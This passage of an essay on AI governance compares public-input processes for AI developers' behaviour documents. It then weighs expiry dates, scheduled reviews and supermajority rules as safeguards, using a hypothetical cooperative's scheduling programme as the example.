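Some AI developers publish documents that state how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. Both companies have revised their documents and experimented with public input. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the resulting principles. In 2025, OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people in several countries and changed some passages of its Model Spec that differed from their views. Each company decided how to use the answers, and participants got no vote on later amendments.

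A document that one company can change on its own is at little risk of gridlock because, in Dziuda and Loeper's terms, a single player decides and doesn't need to defend a default against anyone else. But the company can also remove a protection that users rely on when it issues a new version. Giving users, regulators or outside experts a veto would make such protections more secure, but each of them might then block a useful change for fear of being unable to reverse it.

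Bachmann and colleagues argue that a few decision-makers settle most of the important questions in AI development. They want stakeholders to have a say at every stage, including in deciding whether to build a system, which data to collect and what to train it to achieve. They also want the public to help decide how much weight each group gets at each stage, for instance through a deliberative council advised by experts. Otherwise, developers could use technical arguments to override public input. On this view, a vote on a model's value document would come too late to influence many of the choices that shape the model.

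Comparing two versions of a document shows how public input changed the text. To find out whether the input also changed the model's behavior, developers would have to train otherwise identical models on each version and test both on the same questions. A revised sentence may have no effect, or it may affect answers on topics that nobody discussed.

### Expiry dates, reviews and supermajorities

An expiry date ends a rule unless members renew it. A scheduled review puts the rule on the agenda but leaves it in force if members can't agree. A supermajority requirement lets members propose a change at any time but makes it harder to pass. The table applies each to the June heatwave and to the turns of the 40 B supporters. It assumes that 67 votes are needed to change the programme and the cooperative returns to majority vote if the turn-taking rule lapses.

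| Device | Can everyone get B in June? | Are the B supporters' turns safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | Yes, if A returns automatically in July | No, because the A supporters can refuse to renew the rule |
| Scheduled review | No, because B would still become the default | Only if amending the rule takes more than 60 votes |
| Supermajority amendment | No, for the same reason | Yes, until 67 members oppose them |

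Expiry dates therefore suit programmes better than rights. Forethought's *Better Futures* lists explicitly temporary commitments among the ways to keep options open. Governments already use expiry dates. Britain's income tax lapses unless Parliament renews it every year, and Dziuda and Loeper count 24 American states with laws that automatically close certain public bodies unless legislators act. They warn that parties can also fight over whether to attach an expiry date, because each side may prefer a different permanent default.

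The fallback matters as much as the date. Dziuda and Loeper proved that if the fallback can vary with circumstances, there is always a way to set it in advance that gives at least as much total welfare as using the last decision as the fallback. A single fallback for all circumstances may give less. Some countries already tie defaults to conditions. Sweden, for example, links pensions to life expectancy. The cooperative could make A the fallback in normal months and B in hot ones, which would solve the June problem without a vote. Temperature is a good trigger because the system can't influence it, unlike last month's satisfaction ratings.

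Reviews help most when a rule stays in place only because nobody has re-examined it. Few users of Habermolt ever corrected their agents, and a fixed review date might have prompted more of them to check. But a review, like a new survey, can't correct for the system's influence on members. The cooperative could therefore also invite comments from a similar group that has never used the system.

A supermajority requirement is the best of the three at stopping a temporary majority, but the threshold needs to be some margin above that majority's current size. At 67 votes, a system has to persuade only seven more members before the A supporters can abolish everyone else's turns. At 80, it would have to persuade 20, but 21 members could then block the repair of a bad rule. Requiring two votes a year apart would make brief persuasion less useful without raising the threshold. It would also delay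 urgent corrections, so a group might exempt changes that restore a member's rights.

None of these devices can recover equipment that the cooperative has already sold, so the safeguard for irreversible acts has to come before the decision. A rule that every such sale must wait a month would lose 5 units in the January example, but it would be worthwhile whenever the chance of a lasting reversal was above about 3%.
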